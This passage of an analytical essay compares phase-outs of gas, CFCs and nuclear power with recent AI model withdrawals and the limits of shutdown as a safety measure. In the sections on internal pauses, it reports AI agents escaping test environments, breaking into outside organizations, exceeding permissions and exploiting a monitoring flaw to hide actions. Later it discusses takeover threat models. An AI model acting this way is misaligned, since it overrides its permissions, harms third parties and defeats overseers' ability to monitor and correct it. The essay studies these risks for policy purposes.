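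Geerolf doubts that the elasticity of substitution is constant, because firms replace the easy uses of gas first. A chemical plant can find another source of heat, but it can't make a gas-based product without the gas. If he is right, more time makes a staged withdrawal easier, but each further cut is harder than the last, so the last few percent may take as long as everything before them.

He also shows that the reassuring estimates are sensitive to their assumptions. Gas was only about 1% of the German economy. For a share that small, Moll and colleagues calculate that a 20% cut with an elasticity of 0.05 reduces output by 2.7%, and they conclude that even very low elasticities protect an economy well. With the same elasticity, Geerolf finds that the 30% cut in the original forecast reduces output by 11.3%, about four times as much for a cut only half as large again. About a quarter of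 the published estimates he examined put the elasticity for gas at 0.05 or lower, and from this he derives a 25% chance of a loss that large. He warns against taking such calculations too seriously, and rightly, since a low estimate may come from a weak study. Still, nobody in March 2022 knew the elasticity well enough to rule out a severe recession.

### How much was luck, and who paid

Moll and colleagues estimate that Germany used 142 TWh less gas in 2022 than it normally would have, and that slightly warmer weather explains only 18 TWh of this, although many people credit the good outcome to a mild winter. In December, which was unusually cold, Germans burned 107 TWh, compared with the 123 TWh that would have been normal at those temperatures. Bad luck also kept European power stations from cutting their gas use as forecasters had expected, because many French reactors were out of service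 and a drought reduced hydroelectric power.

Imports mattered far more than the weather. The lost Russian gas equaled 41% of what Germany had been using, and extra deliveries from elsewhere, mostly from Norway and by LNG tanker, supplied 33%. These imports are the best reason not to read too much into the episode. The warnings were about a severe gas shortage, but Germany's gas use fell by only a fifth, partly because it could outbid poorer countries for LNG. Its experience therefore doesn't show what a 40% cut would have done.

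Moll and colleagues argue that an embargo on Russian gas in April would not have been much worse. Germany came out of the winter with about 160 TWh in storage and had imported about 100 TWh of Russian gas since April. Without those imports, it would still have had 60 TWh, a quarter of its storage capacity. They concede that prices would probably have risen sooner and the costs would have been higher. But the calculation shows that the gas would not have run out, provided other suppliers had delivered as much as they did.

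The government also spent heavily, and authorized up to €200 billion of borrowing to protect firms and households. Its relief scheme for gas customers lowered bills while preserving the incentive to use less gas. For a household that used 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year, a price rise from 5 to 25 cents per kilowatt-hour would increase the annual bill from €500 to €2,500. The state paid the difference between 25 cents and 12 cents on 80% of the household's past use, which comes to €1,040, regardless of how much gas it now used. The household would then pay €1,460 if its use stayed the same, or €960 if it cut its use by a fifth. Each kilowatt-hour saved still took 25 cents off the bill, compared with 12 cents under a simple price cap.

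The predicted collapse did not happen, but the subsidies still had a cost. Taxpayers repay the borrowing later, so GDP in 2022 does not show it.

The objection about lasting damage to industry is harder to answer. Geerolf argues that an immediate embargo in March 2022 would have made the most energy-intensive companies shut down rather than switch to something else, and that some might never have reopened because imports would have strengthened their foreign competitors. The cutoff that summer may have done some of the same damage, since output in those industries fell by nearly 20%. Economists could mistake the loss of an industry for successful substitution. Krebs and Weber (2024) report in *Can Price Controls Be Optimal?* that at the start of 2024 German GDP was 7% below its pre-pandemic trend, and real wages 10% below. They think the relief came too late and did too little for manufacturers.

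Those gaps are large, but they include the effects of the pandemic and everything else that went wrong after 2019, so gas can explain only part of them. Krebs, too, was defending an earlier forecast, since he had written one of the studies that predicted losses of up to 12%. The economist James Hamilton objected, in a comment published with the paper by Moll and colleagues, that their formula assumes every worker and machine stays busy while gas is scarce. Many are idle in a recession, so the formula rules one out by assumption. He agreed with them, though, that such effects had been limited in Germany in 2022.

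On this evidence, a rich country with open borders can lose most of its supply of an important fuel in a few months without anything like apraxia. It may also permanently lose part of an industry, and that loss is hard to see in the national total.

### Ozone-depleting chemicals

Germany adjusted to a removal it had not planned, whereas the Montreal Protocol set a schedule. This treaty ended most production of the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Its main targets were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were used to cool refrigerators and air conditioners, make foam, and clean circuit boards.

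The treaty that governments signed in September 1987 only required industrial countries to halve their production and consumption of CFCs by the late 1990s. As substitutes proved easier to find than many manufacturers had expected, governments tightened the schedule in 1990 and again in 1992, eventually requiring industrial countries to phase out CFCs by January 1, 1996. Developing countries had until 2010, and richer countries paid into a fund to help them convert their factories.

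The Montreal Protocol restricted the production and trade of CFCs but left existing equipment alone, so nobody had to throw out a refrigerator. Asthma inhalers that used CFCs were exempt because a patient who can't breathe can go without one for only minutes. The last of these inhalers stayed on sale in the United States until the end of 2013, eighteen years after the general deadline.

Some of the substitutes were stopgaps. Many manufacturers moved to related chemicals that did less harm to ozone, but these later had to be phased out too. Others moved to chemicals that don't harm the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases, and governments agreed in 2016 to cut those as well. Several electronics firms did better by changing their soldering so that it left no residue worth washing off, which meant they no longer needed a solvent.

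The removal was almost complete. After 2012, scientists noticed that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again and traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell once the authorities there cracked down.

### Germany's reactors

Germany's exit from nuclear power took longer and went less smoothly. Reactors supplied nearly 30% of the country's electricity in 2000, when the government agreed with the power companies to close them. A 2002 law capped how much more electricity each plant could produce. In 2010 a new government extended the plants' lives by 8 to 14 years, but it reversed the decision a few months later, after the accident at Fukushima in Japan. Eight of the seventeen reactors closed in 2011. The other nine got individual closing dates, the last of them December 31, 2022. After years in court, the power companies received about €2.4 billion in compensation.

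The final shutdown date fell during the gas crisis. Three reactors had closed on schedule at the end of 2021, removing 32 TWh from the supply just before the crisis began. In October 2022, Scholz ordered the remaining three to keep running until April 15, 2023. They ran through the winter on the fuel they already had and closed on that day, fifteen weeks late after more than twenty years of planning.

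The postponement shows that a staged withdrawal can survive an emergency if somebody can delay a step without abandoning the plan, though opponents of the exit took the delay as proof that the exit was a mistake. The delay depended on engineers being able to keep the plants running a little longer, which would have been much harder if the operators had already dismantled them.

Renewable sources grew from about 6% of German electricity use in 2000 to 46% in 2022, which more than covered what the nuclear reactors had supplied. Germany may still have been worse off for closing the reactors, because coal plants ran more than they would have otherwise. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2019 that the additional air pollution was killing about 1,100 people a year.

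Japan, by comparison, shut down its reactors without a schedule. They produced about 30% of its electricity before Fukushima and almost none a year or so later. Bachmann and colleagues cite estimates that electricity prices rose by 10% to 40%, depending on the region. Japan could replace the lost power with gas because it happened to have built more LNG terminals than it needed.

### What a staged withdrawal needs

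Scholars of technology have written far more about how it arrives than about how people get rid of it. A group around the University of Twente in the Netherlands has tried to correct this, beginning with *The discontinuation of socio-technical systems as a governance problem* (Stegmaier, Kuhlmann and Visser, 2014). In a later chapter, Stegmaier defines discontinuation as an actively pursued exit, and calls it the opposite of continuation, not of innovation. This distinction matters in practice because a government that pays for a new technology doesn't necessarily remove the old one. Germany, for example, burned large amounts of coal through two decades of building wind turbines.

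*Killing the coal*, a study of the end of coal energy, distinguishes fading out, which happens on its own, from phasing out, which takes effort. It adds that a few parts of a technology stop abruptly, while most disappear gradually and never completely. Old refrigerators that still contain CFCs are an example of this gradual, incomplete removal. *Destabilisation and discontinuation of and by innovation* lists "aftercare", the work of managing what a discontinued system leaves behind, as one scenario of decline. Germany's reactors, for example, no longer produce power, but the country has yet to choose a site for their most dangerous waste.

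This research offers useful distinctions but no tested method for removing a technology. In *Technologies in Decline*, Koretsky, Stegmaier and colleagues ask under which conditions people abandon technologies, and in the conclusions Koretsky and colleagues stress that the possible approaches vary widely. Any list of conditions therefore has to come from comparing cases, and three or four cases can't prove much.

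The most obvious condition for removing a technology in stages is that people have another way to perform its function before the deadline. The replacement may be worse or temporary, as the first replacements for CFCs were. Spare capacity helps a great deal, and much of it existed for unrelated reasons. Germany had idle coal plants and neighbors with LNG terminals, and Japan had its own terminals.

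Dates matter because they help people decide when to invest. Bachmann and colleagues wanted the German government to commit to high gas prices for a long period, so that factory owners who bought new equipment would not regret it when gas became cheap again. The CFC schedule became stricter over time, which rewarded firms that had moved early. Germany's reversals of 2010 and 2011 had the opposite effect, and taxpayers ended up compensating companies for investments that the first reversal had encouraged. AI companies now also publish retirement dates for their models, but with much shorter notice.

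Exemptions keep the hardest uses from delaying the rest, but somebody will try to widen them. When the European Union phased out ordinary light bulbs from 2009, a German importer sold them as small electric heaters. The bulbs do turn most of their power into heat, but the authorities stopped him. The inhaler exemption caused less trouble because it covered one product and ended when patients had a replacement.

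Finally, somebody usually has to compensate the people who lose out. The ozone fund, the reactor settlement and the gas payments each did this differently. German manufacturers who thought they got too little are among those least convinced that the gas cutoff went well.

### Systems that nobody has tried to remove

A defender of Winner can reply that none of these countries dismantled a system. Germany kept its gas pipes and boilers and got the gas from elsewhere. People still had refrigerators after CFCs were phased out, and the grid still delivered power after the reactors shut down. In each case, people removed one way of providing a service but kept the service. Nobody has phased out electricity, and the table suggests why. With a low elasticity, losing most of it would do nearly as much damage as Winner feared, and losing all of it would mean losing everything.

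This reply is largely correct, but anyone who makes it concedes a lot. Winner's claim was about major systems in general, and many people, including a chancellor and the head of the world's largest chemical company, said in early 2022 that Russian gas was as indispensable as electricity. If they could be that wrong, then calling a system indispensable is weak evidence that it is, until somebody has traced what relies on it and looked for alternatives.

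A bigger problem is that the technologies on record as removed are likely to be the replaceable ones, because governments mostly set a removal date when a substitute is already in sight. Technologies that looked irreplaceable never got a date, and nobody wrote their history. Even some removals that did get a date have been forgotten because they failed. After a referendum in 1980, Sweden's parliament decided to close all of the country's reactors by 2010. It closed two, gave up the deadline in the 1990s for lack of a replacement, and later allowed new reactors. Six of the old ones still run. Thirty years' notice was not enough, which suggests that time alone does not solve the problem.

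These cases show that people can sometimes remove embedded technologies, but not what fraction they could remove. They also suggest looking for a substitute before debating anything else.

They also leave out what happens before anyone thinks of removing a technology. Advance notice raises the elasticity once a decision is made, but decades of ordinary use before then can lower it, as people scrap the older equipment and forget how to run it. In 1899, electric motors provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and most homes still had oil or gas lamps. A ban on electricity that year would have inconvenienced mainly the rich. By 1929, motors provided more than three quarters of factory power, and factories had scrapped many of their steam engines.

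## What happened when AI systems were withdrawn

AI systems have been in ordinary use for only a few years, but companies and one government have already withdrawn several of them. Most of these decisions met resistance, and some did not last.

When a company restores a withdrawn AI system, the reversal is a sign of apraxia, and so evidence for Winner, only if the withdrawal interrupted services that people could not do without. A company may also bring a model back for other reasons, such as customers' attachment to it, a better contract, the revenue, or the threat of losing business to a rival.

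The table compares four withdrawals that affected, or would have affected, people outside the company that made the model.

| Withdrawal | Who ordered it | Notice | What users had instead | Who lost out | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, August 2025 | OpenAI | None | GPT-5 | Users who were attached to it or had fitted their work to it | Back within days for paying users |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, February 2026 | OpenAI | 15 days | Newer versions of GPT-5 | A smaller group of the same users | Not reversed |
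| Claude at the Pentagon, from March 2026 | The president and the defense secretary | 6 months | Other companies' models, or manual work | Anthropic, contractors and military staff | Still in force in November 2026, with an appeal pending |
| OpenAI's models in Cursor, planned for November 2026 | OpenAI | 76 days | Claude, Cursor's own models and others | Users who wanted OpenAI's newest models | Postponed, then cancelled |

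### GPT-4o

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and several other older models from ChatGPT. Everyone could still get questions answered, but many users disagreed with OpenAI's view that the new model was better at nearly everything. Some had instructions and routines that suited GPT-4o and worked badly with GPT-5. Others missed GPT-4o's warmth and wrote about losing a friend. GPT-5 also made a poor first impression because the software that chose between its faster and slower versions failed for part of the first day.

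Sam Altman promised within about a day of GPT-4o's removal that paying subscribers would get it back, and they had it within days. He later called it a mistake to remove models so suddenly when people relied on them for their work. He also said people seemed more attached to particular models than to earlier technologies.

This attachment is hard to assess with the test of dependence, which deliberately lists functions rather than products. GPT-5 restores the function in seconds for a user who wants help with a letter. But if a user wants to talk to GPT-4o in particular, the product is the function, so no substitute exists and the substitution time is infinite. That user may well depend on the model, but the loss doesn't spread, because nothing else stops when one person loses a conversation partner.

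Developers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's API in August, so firms that had built products on it were not affected. Disruption to those products therefore can't explain why OpenAI reversed its decision. OpenAI restored the model only to paying subscribers, a minority of ChatGPT's users, which suggests it was protecting its subscriptions as well as responding to distress.

On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT for the second time, on February 13, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. That was still several hundred thousand people, and the percentage was low partly because the total included everyone on the free version, who could not choose GPT-4o. Users protested and signed petitions again, but this time OpenAI removed the model on schedule and did not bring it back.

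By then users had had six months to try the newer models, and OpenAI had given them settings to make those models friendlier. Some of the unhappiest customers may also have left. The case for keeping GPT-4o had weakened too, because families had sued OpenAI over suicides they blamed partly on conversations with it. It is hard to say which of these changes mattered most, but OpenAI failed when it tried to remove the model without notice and succeeded after the old and new models had run side by side.

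### The order to stop using Claude

The largest withdrawal so far began with a contract dispute. Anthropic had announced a $200 million defense contract in July 2025, and Claude became the first AI model approved for classified military networks. The Pentagon then wanted permission for "all lawful uses" of the model. Anthropic would not drop its restrictions on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans.

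In February 2026, President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but allowed a six-month transition. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government had typically used for foreign adversaries. He issued the formal determination four days later, on March 3, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Contractors also had to stop using Claude.

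People who worked with Claude said it would be hard to replace. The most detailed account from that month is Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), based largely on anonymous interviews with staff, former officials and contractors. Some military users were slow to comply. Others complied but prepared to return to Claude because they expected the two sides to settle. An official said staff now did some searches of large datasets by hand, with tools such as Microsoft Excel. Joe Saunders, who runs the security company RunSafe, estimated that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months, two or three times as long as the order allowed.

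Some of these complaints describe a preference. A contractor who says that Claude "is the best" and that Grok gives inconsistent answers is describing a worse tool, and Excel is slow but works. The certification problem is more serious because it prevents people from using even an alternative they have and like. But the Pentagon largely controls its own certification, so it could presumably speed this up, while a hospital or bank facing an outside regulator could not.

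Maven is a system for intelligence analysis and targeting supplied by the software company Palantir. Two people familiar with it told Military Times that it used many prompts and workflows built with Claude Code. The code would keep running without Claude, but somebody would have to recheck the prompts with any new model.

#### Exemptions and deadlines

The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, signed a memo allowing units to apply for exemptions to keep using Claude, Financial Express reported in *Anthropic can still be used by Trump’s Pentagon*. Exemptions were for "mission-critical activities" with no viable alternative, and applicants had to explain how they would limit the risk. The memo also prioritized removing Claude from the most sensitive systems, including those for nuclear weapons and missile defense.

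The Pentagon wanted Claude removed first from the systems where a failure would be worst. Governments did the reverse when they phased out CFCs, and patients who needed inhalers were among the last to stop using the chemicals. The difference makes sense because those governments feared losing the inhalers, while the Pentagon considered Claude's supplier a danger. A unit running one of the most critical systems therefore had the most urgent deadline and possibly also the best case for an exemption.

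Six months after the designation, the move was unfinished. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported on September 11 that the Pentagon expected to complete it within weeks. If it did, the replacement took about seven months, one month longer than the order allowed and at least five months shorter than Saunders had predicted. At the end of August, the Pentagon also expanded the alternatives for general office use by adding ChatGPT and Grok to an internal AI portal that already offered Gemini, according to Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*.

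This was a staged withdrawal under difficult conditions, and there is no public sign that it stopped a military operation. Secrecy makes that weaker evidence than it would be in a civilian case, and losing a system can worsen analysis without stopping an operation. The Pentagon also never lost Claude suddenly. War with Iran began within days of the dispute, and Claude reportedly remained in use to support American operations after the designation. Officials who had called the supplier a security risk evidently chose to accept that risk for a while rather than switch Claude off in the middle of a war.

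#### The court cases

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because Hegseth had used two different laws. In August, a federal court in California found that the designation was unlawful and that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about how its models should be used. On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one.

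The government had shown the appeals court that Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had objected to a possible military operation as a breach of its terms. According to a summary by the law firm Steptoe, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the Pentagon feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. The court found that fear reasonable and did not require bad intent by Anthropic.

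Winner expected the fear of a breakdown to protect a system from removal. Here officials used much the same fear as a reason to remove it, since a model that soldiers rely on gives its maker power over them. Both arguments can be right, because if losing Claude during an operation would be disastrous, that is a reason not to switch it off today and also a reason to stop relying on it before somebody else switches it off.

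After the ruling, contractors may have to find out where they use Anthropic's products for government work, directly or indirectly, and report it under some contracts, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). They would then be tracing their suppliers only after the decision. Franklin Turner, a lawyer who specializes in government contracts, said that most vendors would find it very hard to certify that they had removed Anthropic from their entire supply chain. For example, their software might contain freely shared code that Claude had written.

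Seventeen former national security officials made a related complaint in October, when they asked the full appeals court to reconsider. They argued that Hegseth had decided first and found his reasons afterward, without properly assessing the consequences or the alternatives. They also pointed out that the Pentagon was still interested in Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with advanced cybersecurity abilities. On November 18, the government urged the court to reject a rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The designation was still in force then.

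### Fable 5's 18 days

Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026 and was then unavailable for about 18 days. The suspension lasted much longer than an ordinary outage, but it came so soon after the launch that few customers can have come to depend on the model. A firm that loses a new model within a week or so of adopting it still has its old instructions, and its staff remember how to use the previous model. Anthropic's earlier models kept running, so many customers could probably go back by changing a setting.

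The same suspension a year later could have done far more harm, because by then firms might have rewritten their products around Fable 5 and Anthropic might have retired the models it replaced. A provider that wants to be able to withdraw a new model therefore has a reason to keep the old one available for some time.

### Cursor

OpenAI announced that it would withdraw its models from Cursor and prepared its customers for the change, but did not carry it out. SpaceX had completed its $60 billion purchase of the coding tool on August 14, 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI gave notice in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it intended to stop supplying the models on November 12.

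OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms. Musk had admitted under oath that his AI company had broken them. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* explains that the admission concerned distillation, training one model on the output of another. The contract let OpenAI cancel after a change of ownership, but only within a limited period, so if it had waited to see how SpaceX behaved, it might have lost the right to leave.

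The 76 days' notice was the most the contract allowed. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) listed three ways for developers to prepare. They could connect Cursor to their own OpenAI accounts and pay separately, though this would not work for autocomplete or background agents. They could install OpenAI's Codex inside Cursor. Or they could switch to Claude or another model that Cursor offered, which required no action from many people.

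Michael Truell, Cursor's chief executive, put OpenAI's share at about 5%. Tom's Guide reported this as a share of the traffic to models and Engadget as a share of customers, which could be quite different numbers. Truell also had a reason to make the loss sound small. Even if the true share was several times larger, Cursor could have carried on without OpenAI. Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown promised more computing capacity for Claude in Cursor.

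On November 12, OpenAI extended the deadline instead of cutting access. On December 2, it announced a new agreement that keeps its models in the product, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that existing models had worked throughout. The announced withdrawal's one effect was on future models, which OpenAI had refused to supply under the old contract. The new agreement includes the whole GPT-6 family.

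OpenAI attributed its reversal to "important technical progress" and stronger protections for its models and their output, but neither company has explained what these are. They also did not disclose the financial terms, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* reports guesses from the news site TechCrunch that OpenAI may have wanted the revenue before selling shares to the public, and that SpaceX may have wanted OpenAI as a customer for its data centers. Nobody has confirmed either guess, but a commercial motive is much more plausible than a wish to help programmers who would have lost access.

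The reversal may make a later withdrawal harder. Developers who ignored the November deadline lost nothing, and those who moved their work elsewhere turned out not to have needed to. The Pentagon staff who complied with the order while preparing to return to Claude were also betting that the withdrawal would not last. If enough people expect a deadline to slip, few of them will have a substitute ready when a system is withdrawn on schedule.

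### Pauses inside the companies

Companies have also stopped work that had few or no outside users. OpenAI did so twice in 2026 after its AI agents got out of their test environments. In July, some of these agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI announced on August 18 that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28.

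The second pause was shorter but broader. On September 20, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and using them internally for work that involved other software. Customers could still use ChatGPT.

OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. They found several ways out, including previously unknown flaws in software that OpenAI uses, one of them in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. OpenAI fixed what the agents had found and resumed work on October 1, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI still relied on AI during the pause, because it needed the agents to make restarting safe.

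The public learned of the restart only on October 23. A day earlier, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research had described other weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's systems during a review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators it had repaired every flaw that affected the safeguards on its working systems, but they had not verified the repairs (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). Outsiders therefore had to take OpenAI's word that it restarted because the work was safe and not because its competitors were still training.

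Anthropic reported a pause on August 31, after its models had broken into three organizations during badly configured tests. It stopped using some of its riskier training environments for several weeks and halted cybersecurity evaluations by outside partners. The rest of its training could continue.

The Wall Street Journal reported on September 28 that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its permissions in internal tests. On November 17, OpenAI instead released GPT-6.2 Astra, which *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) describes as an upgrade for professional work at a lower cost. Customers waited a few weeks for an improvement but lost nothing they were already using. The new release doesn't by itself show that OpenAI had solved the earlier model's problem.

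These pauses were easy to tolerate because each one mainly disadvantaged the company that ordered it. OpenAI did not have to give customers notice, find them a substitute or compensate them. It lost some time to its rivals, which is a real disadvantage in this industry, but it could end the pause whenever it thought that disadvantage was too great.

### Why decisions were reversed or delayed

None of the reversals followed the interruption of an essential service. OpenAI restored GPT-4o because users were attached to it, and probably also because of subscription revenue. OpenAI and SpaceX settled the Cursor dispute by contract before anyone had lost an existing model, and both had financial and competitive interests at stake. OpenAI ended the training pauses when it decided it had made enough repairs.

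Only the delay at the Pentagon might reflect real dependence. If an analysis team can't go more than a day without its tools during a war, and getting another model approved takes at least several months, the team depends on Claude unless it can do the analysis by hand in time. The complaints from March don't show how many teams were in that position, because staff who merely preferred Claude also complained.

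Davies's exemptions would be a better guide to the Pentagon's dependence on Claude, since each applicant had to show that no viable alternative existed. If the Pentagon granted only a handful, that dependence was narrow, but if it granted hundreds, the October date means much less than it appears to. The Pentagon confirmed that the memo exists but declined to comment further.

Even a team that depends on Claude can give it up if the replacement is ready first. The Pentagon seems to have roughly met its own deadline for doing this, even though a court case gave everyone involved a reason to wait.

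In every one of these cases, other models kept running. People who lost GPT-4o had GPT-5, the Pentagon could turn to Google, OpenAI and SpaceXAI, and the training pauses did not affect the models the public was using. Programmers in Italy could still use Copilot during the country's 2023 ban on ChatGPT. None of these cases therefore shows what would happen if all large models stopped at once. The closest example is the handful of Pentagon staff who went back to searching their data in Excel, and nobody has published how long it took them.

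## What dependence does to safety arguments that rely on shutdown

One reason people often give for considering the risks of AI acceptable is that somebody could switch off a dangerous system. The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026 only partly support this argument, because in an emergency there might be no other model to replace the one switched off. The degree to which dependence weakens the argument also varies with what people claim they could switch off, and when.

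### From Turing's power switch to a global halt

The simplest claim, that people can always unplug the machine, is almost as old as the computer. In a BBC radio talk in May 1951, the British mathematician Alan Turing considered what would happen if machines came to think better than people, and mentioned keeping them subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". He did not find this very comforting, and said that even if it worked, people should feel greatly humbled as a species. In another lecture that year, quoted in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025), he said he expected machines to take control at some stage.

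*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) says that unplugging an AI system works only if people recognize the danger in time, trace it to components they can reach, and interrupt it without creating a greater hazard. These conditions often hold for one model on known machines. But the harmful process may continue after the model stops if other people or programs have already acted on its output. For example, switching off a coding assistant does not remove the faulty code it wrote last month. Dependence makes it more likely that switching a system off will create a greater hazard than leaving it on. It can also delay the recognition of danger, because people who need a system have a reason not to look hard for its faults.

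Safety plans more often treat shutdown as the last of several safeguards. Suppose that testing misses one dangerous model in ten, that monitoring after release misses one in ten of those, and that shutdown fails one time in ten. If the failures are independent, one dangerous model in 1,000 gets past all the safeguards. If the people in charge are so reluctant to lose the service that they fail to shut it down in time in half of cases, one in 200 does.

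The failures are probably not independent either. A company that rushed its testing because customers were waiting will have the same customers in mind when it considers a shutdown. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, notes that shutdown on human orders requires people to judge when a system should stop and then act on that judgment, though they may be tempted to keep enjoying its benefits.

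Governance researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, think AI is likely to cause human extinction on its present course, and they want governments to build the ability to halt it. MIRI does not claim that anyone could stop AI today. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, call this ability an Off Switch. It consists of the technical, legal and institutional means for a legitimate authority, such as the UN Security Council or a coalition of states, to halt all dangerous AI development and deployment worldwide, for decades if necessary. The switch could have levels, so that the authority could stop only some activities. Barnett and Scher point out that governments could build it without first agreeing on how dangerous AI is.

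They also see a difficulty closely related to dependence. The technologies that countries have jointly restricted in the past often offered modest short-term benefits. AI will probably be extremely useful, economically and militarily, before it reaches the point where they think progress must stop.

Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, list the tools a halt would need and rate how ready each one is. They see no technological hurdles to controls at data centers, such as kill switches for chips, but restrictions built into the chips themselves do not yet have working prototypes. Shutting down AI that stays in data centers would be fairly simple. For AI that has spread to personal computers, they suggest research on last resorts such as shutting down parts of the electrical grid. A deliberate blackout would also stop the services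 that Spain lost in its 2025 blackout.

The list covers chips, factories, models and researchers, but no tool for keeping a hospital or freight company working during the halt. The closest entry is circuit breakers for stock markets, power grids and supply chains, which would limit the spread of failures that AI causes. Barnett and Scher also ask whether there are several independent ways to shut off a data center, but these would only provide a backup if one shutoff method failed, and wouldn't help the people who rely on the data center.

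### What the law requires

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have required developers to build the capability to "promptly enact a full shutdown" before training a very large model. When using that capability, a developer would have had to take into account, as appropriate, the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. A full shutdown covered training and every copy under the developer's control, but not copies held by others.

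The duty to consider infrastructure was sensible but hard to carry out. A provider knows its direct customers, but it may not know that one of them sells software to a water company. The bill did not say how much disruption would justify a delay or require anyone to reduce the disruption beforehand. A developer that wanted to keep its model running could have cited the infrastructure clause as its reason.

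Under the bill, $500 million of damage could count as a "critical harm" if an AI model caused it in certain ways. The three-hour failure in the earlier example cost $48 per employee. At that rate, a shutdown affecting about 10.4 million workers would do $500 million of damage. In a mild case, the shutdown might therefore cause as much harm as it prevented.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, mainly because it regulated models by their size and cost without enough regard for where people use them. SB 53, a narrower law he signed a year later, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but does not require them to be able to shut a model down.

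Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to halt it in a safe state, using a "stop" button or something similar. High-risk systems include those that sort emergency patients or control safety functions in the water supply. The duty does not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the EU has postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 and, in some cases, August 2028. But a state that is safe for the software may be unsafe for the people who depend on it. If a program that sorts emergency patients stops without losing data, the hospital still has a waiting room full of patients to sort.

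The Act doesn't require a stop button for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. But the European Commission, which has had enforcement powers over these models since August 2026, can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall one. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission may hold talks with the provider first, so the procedure suits a dispute that lasts weeks better than an emergency that lasts hours. These provisions don't require the provider's customers to prepare for losing the model.

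### The claim that switching off would be suicide

The best-known statement of the objection from dependence comes from Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who killed three people with homemade bombs. He predicted that people would leave more and more decisions to machines because the machines' decisions gave better results. Eventually the decisions needed to keep society running would be too complex for people to make, and people would depend on the machines so much that "turning them off would amount to suicide". Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, quoted the passage in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an essay published in Wired in April 2000. Joy had found it in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil and learned only afterward that Kaczynski had written it. He condemned the murders but saw some merit in the reasoning.

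Kaczynski's prediction combines a claim about the harm of switching machines off with a claim about competence. The first is Winner's argument in stronger words and has the same weaknesses, because it leaves out advance notice and the harm of leaving dangerous machines on.

Druzin and colleagues similarly warn that if AI becomes part of power grids, communications and the financial system, people may be unable to shut it down without "civilizational-disrupting costs". They don't estimate the damage. The outages researchers have measured so far did far less harm, so the warning can only be about a deeper dependence in the future.

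The claim about competence is harder to dismiss, because people who no longer understand a system may be unable to tell whether it should stop. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues extended this worry from people's understanding to their power. They argued that economies and states serve human interests partly because they need human workers, consumers, soldiers and taxpayers. If AI takes over more of these roles, people lose some of the influence that came from being needed, even if no machine turns against them. For example, a government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to listen to citizens who want those companies closed.

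This kind of dependence makes a shutdown more disruptive and also changes who decides whether the disruption is acceptable. It would also develop slowly, so switching off might never seem urgent on any particular day. Sienicki and Sienicki ask whether people could reverse such a transfer of decisions in practice, since a legal right to do so is not enough. Kulveit and colleagues described a mechanism that could operate but did not measure how far it had gone.

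### When a stop is worth its cost

A simple rule compares the danger of continuing with the cost of stopping:

Stop if p × H > C

Here p is the probability of a catastrophe if the system keeps running, H is the harm that stopping would avert, and C is the cost of the stop. Dividing both sides by H gives the lowest probability that justifies a stop, which is C/H. Suppose the catastrophe would do $10 trillion of harm, about a third of what the United States produces in a year:

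| Cost of stopping | Probability above which stopping is justified |
|---|---|
| $50 billion | 0.5% |
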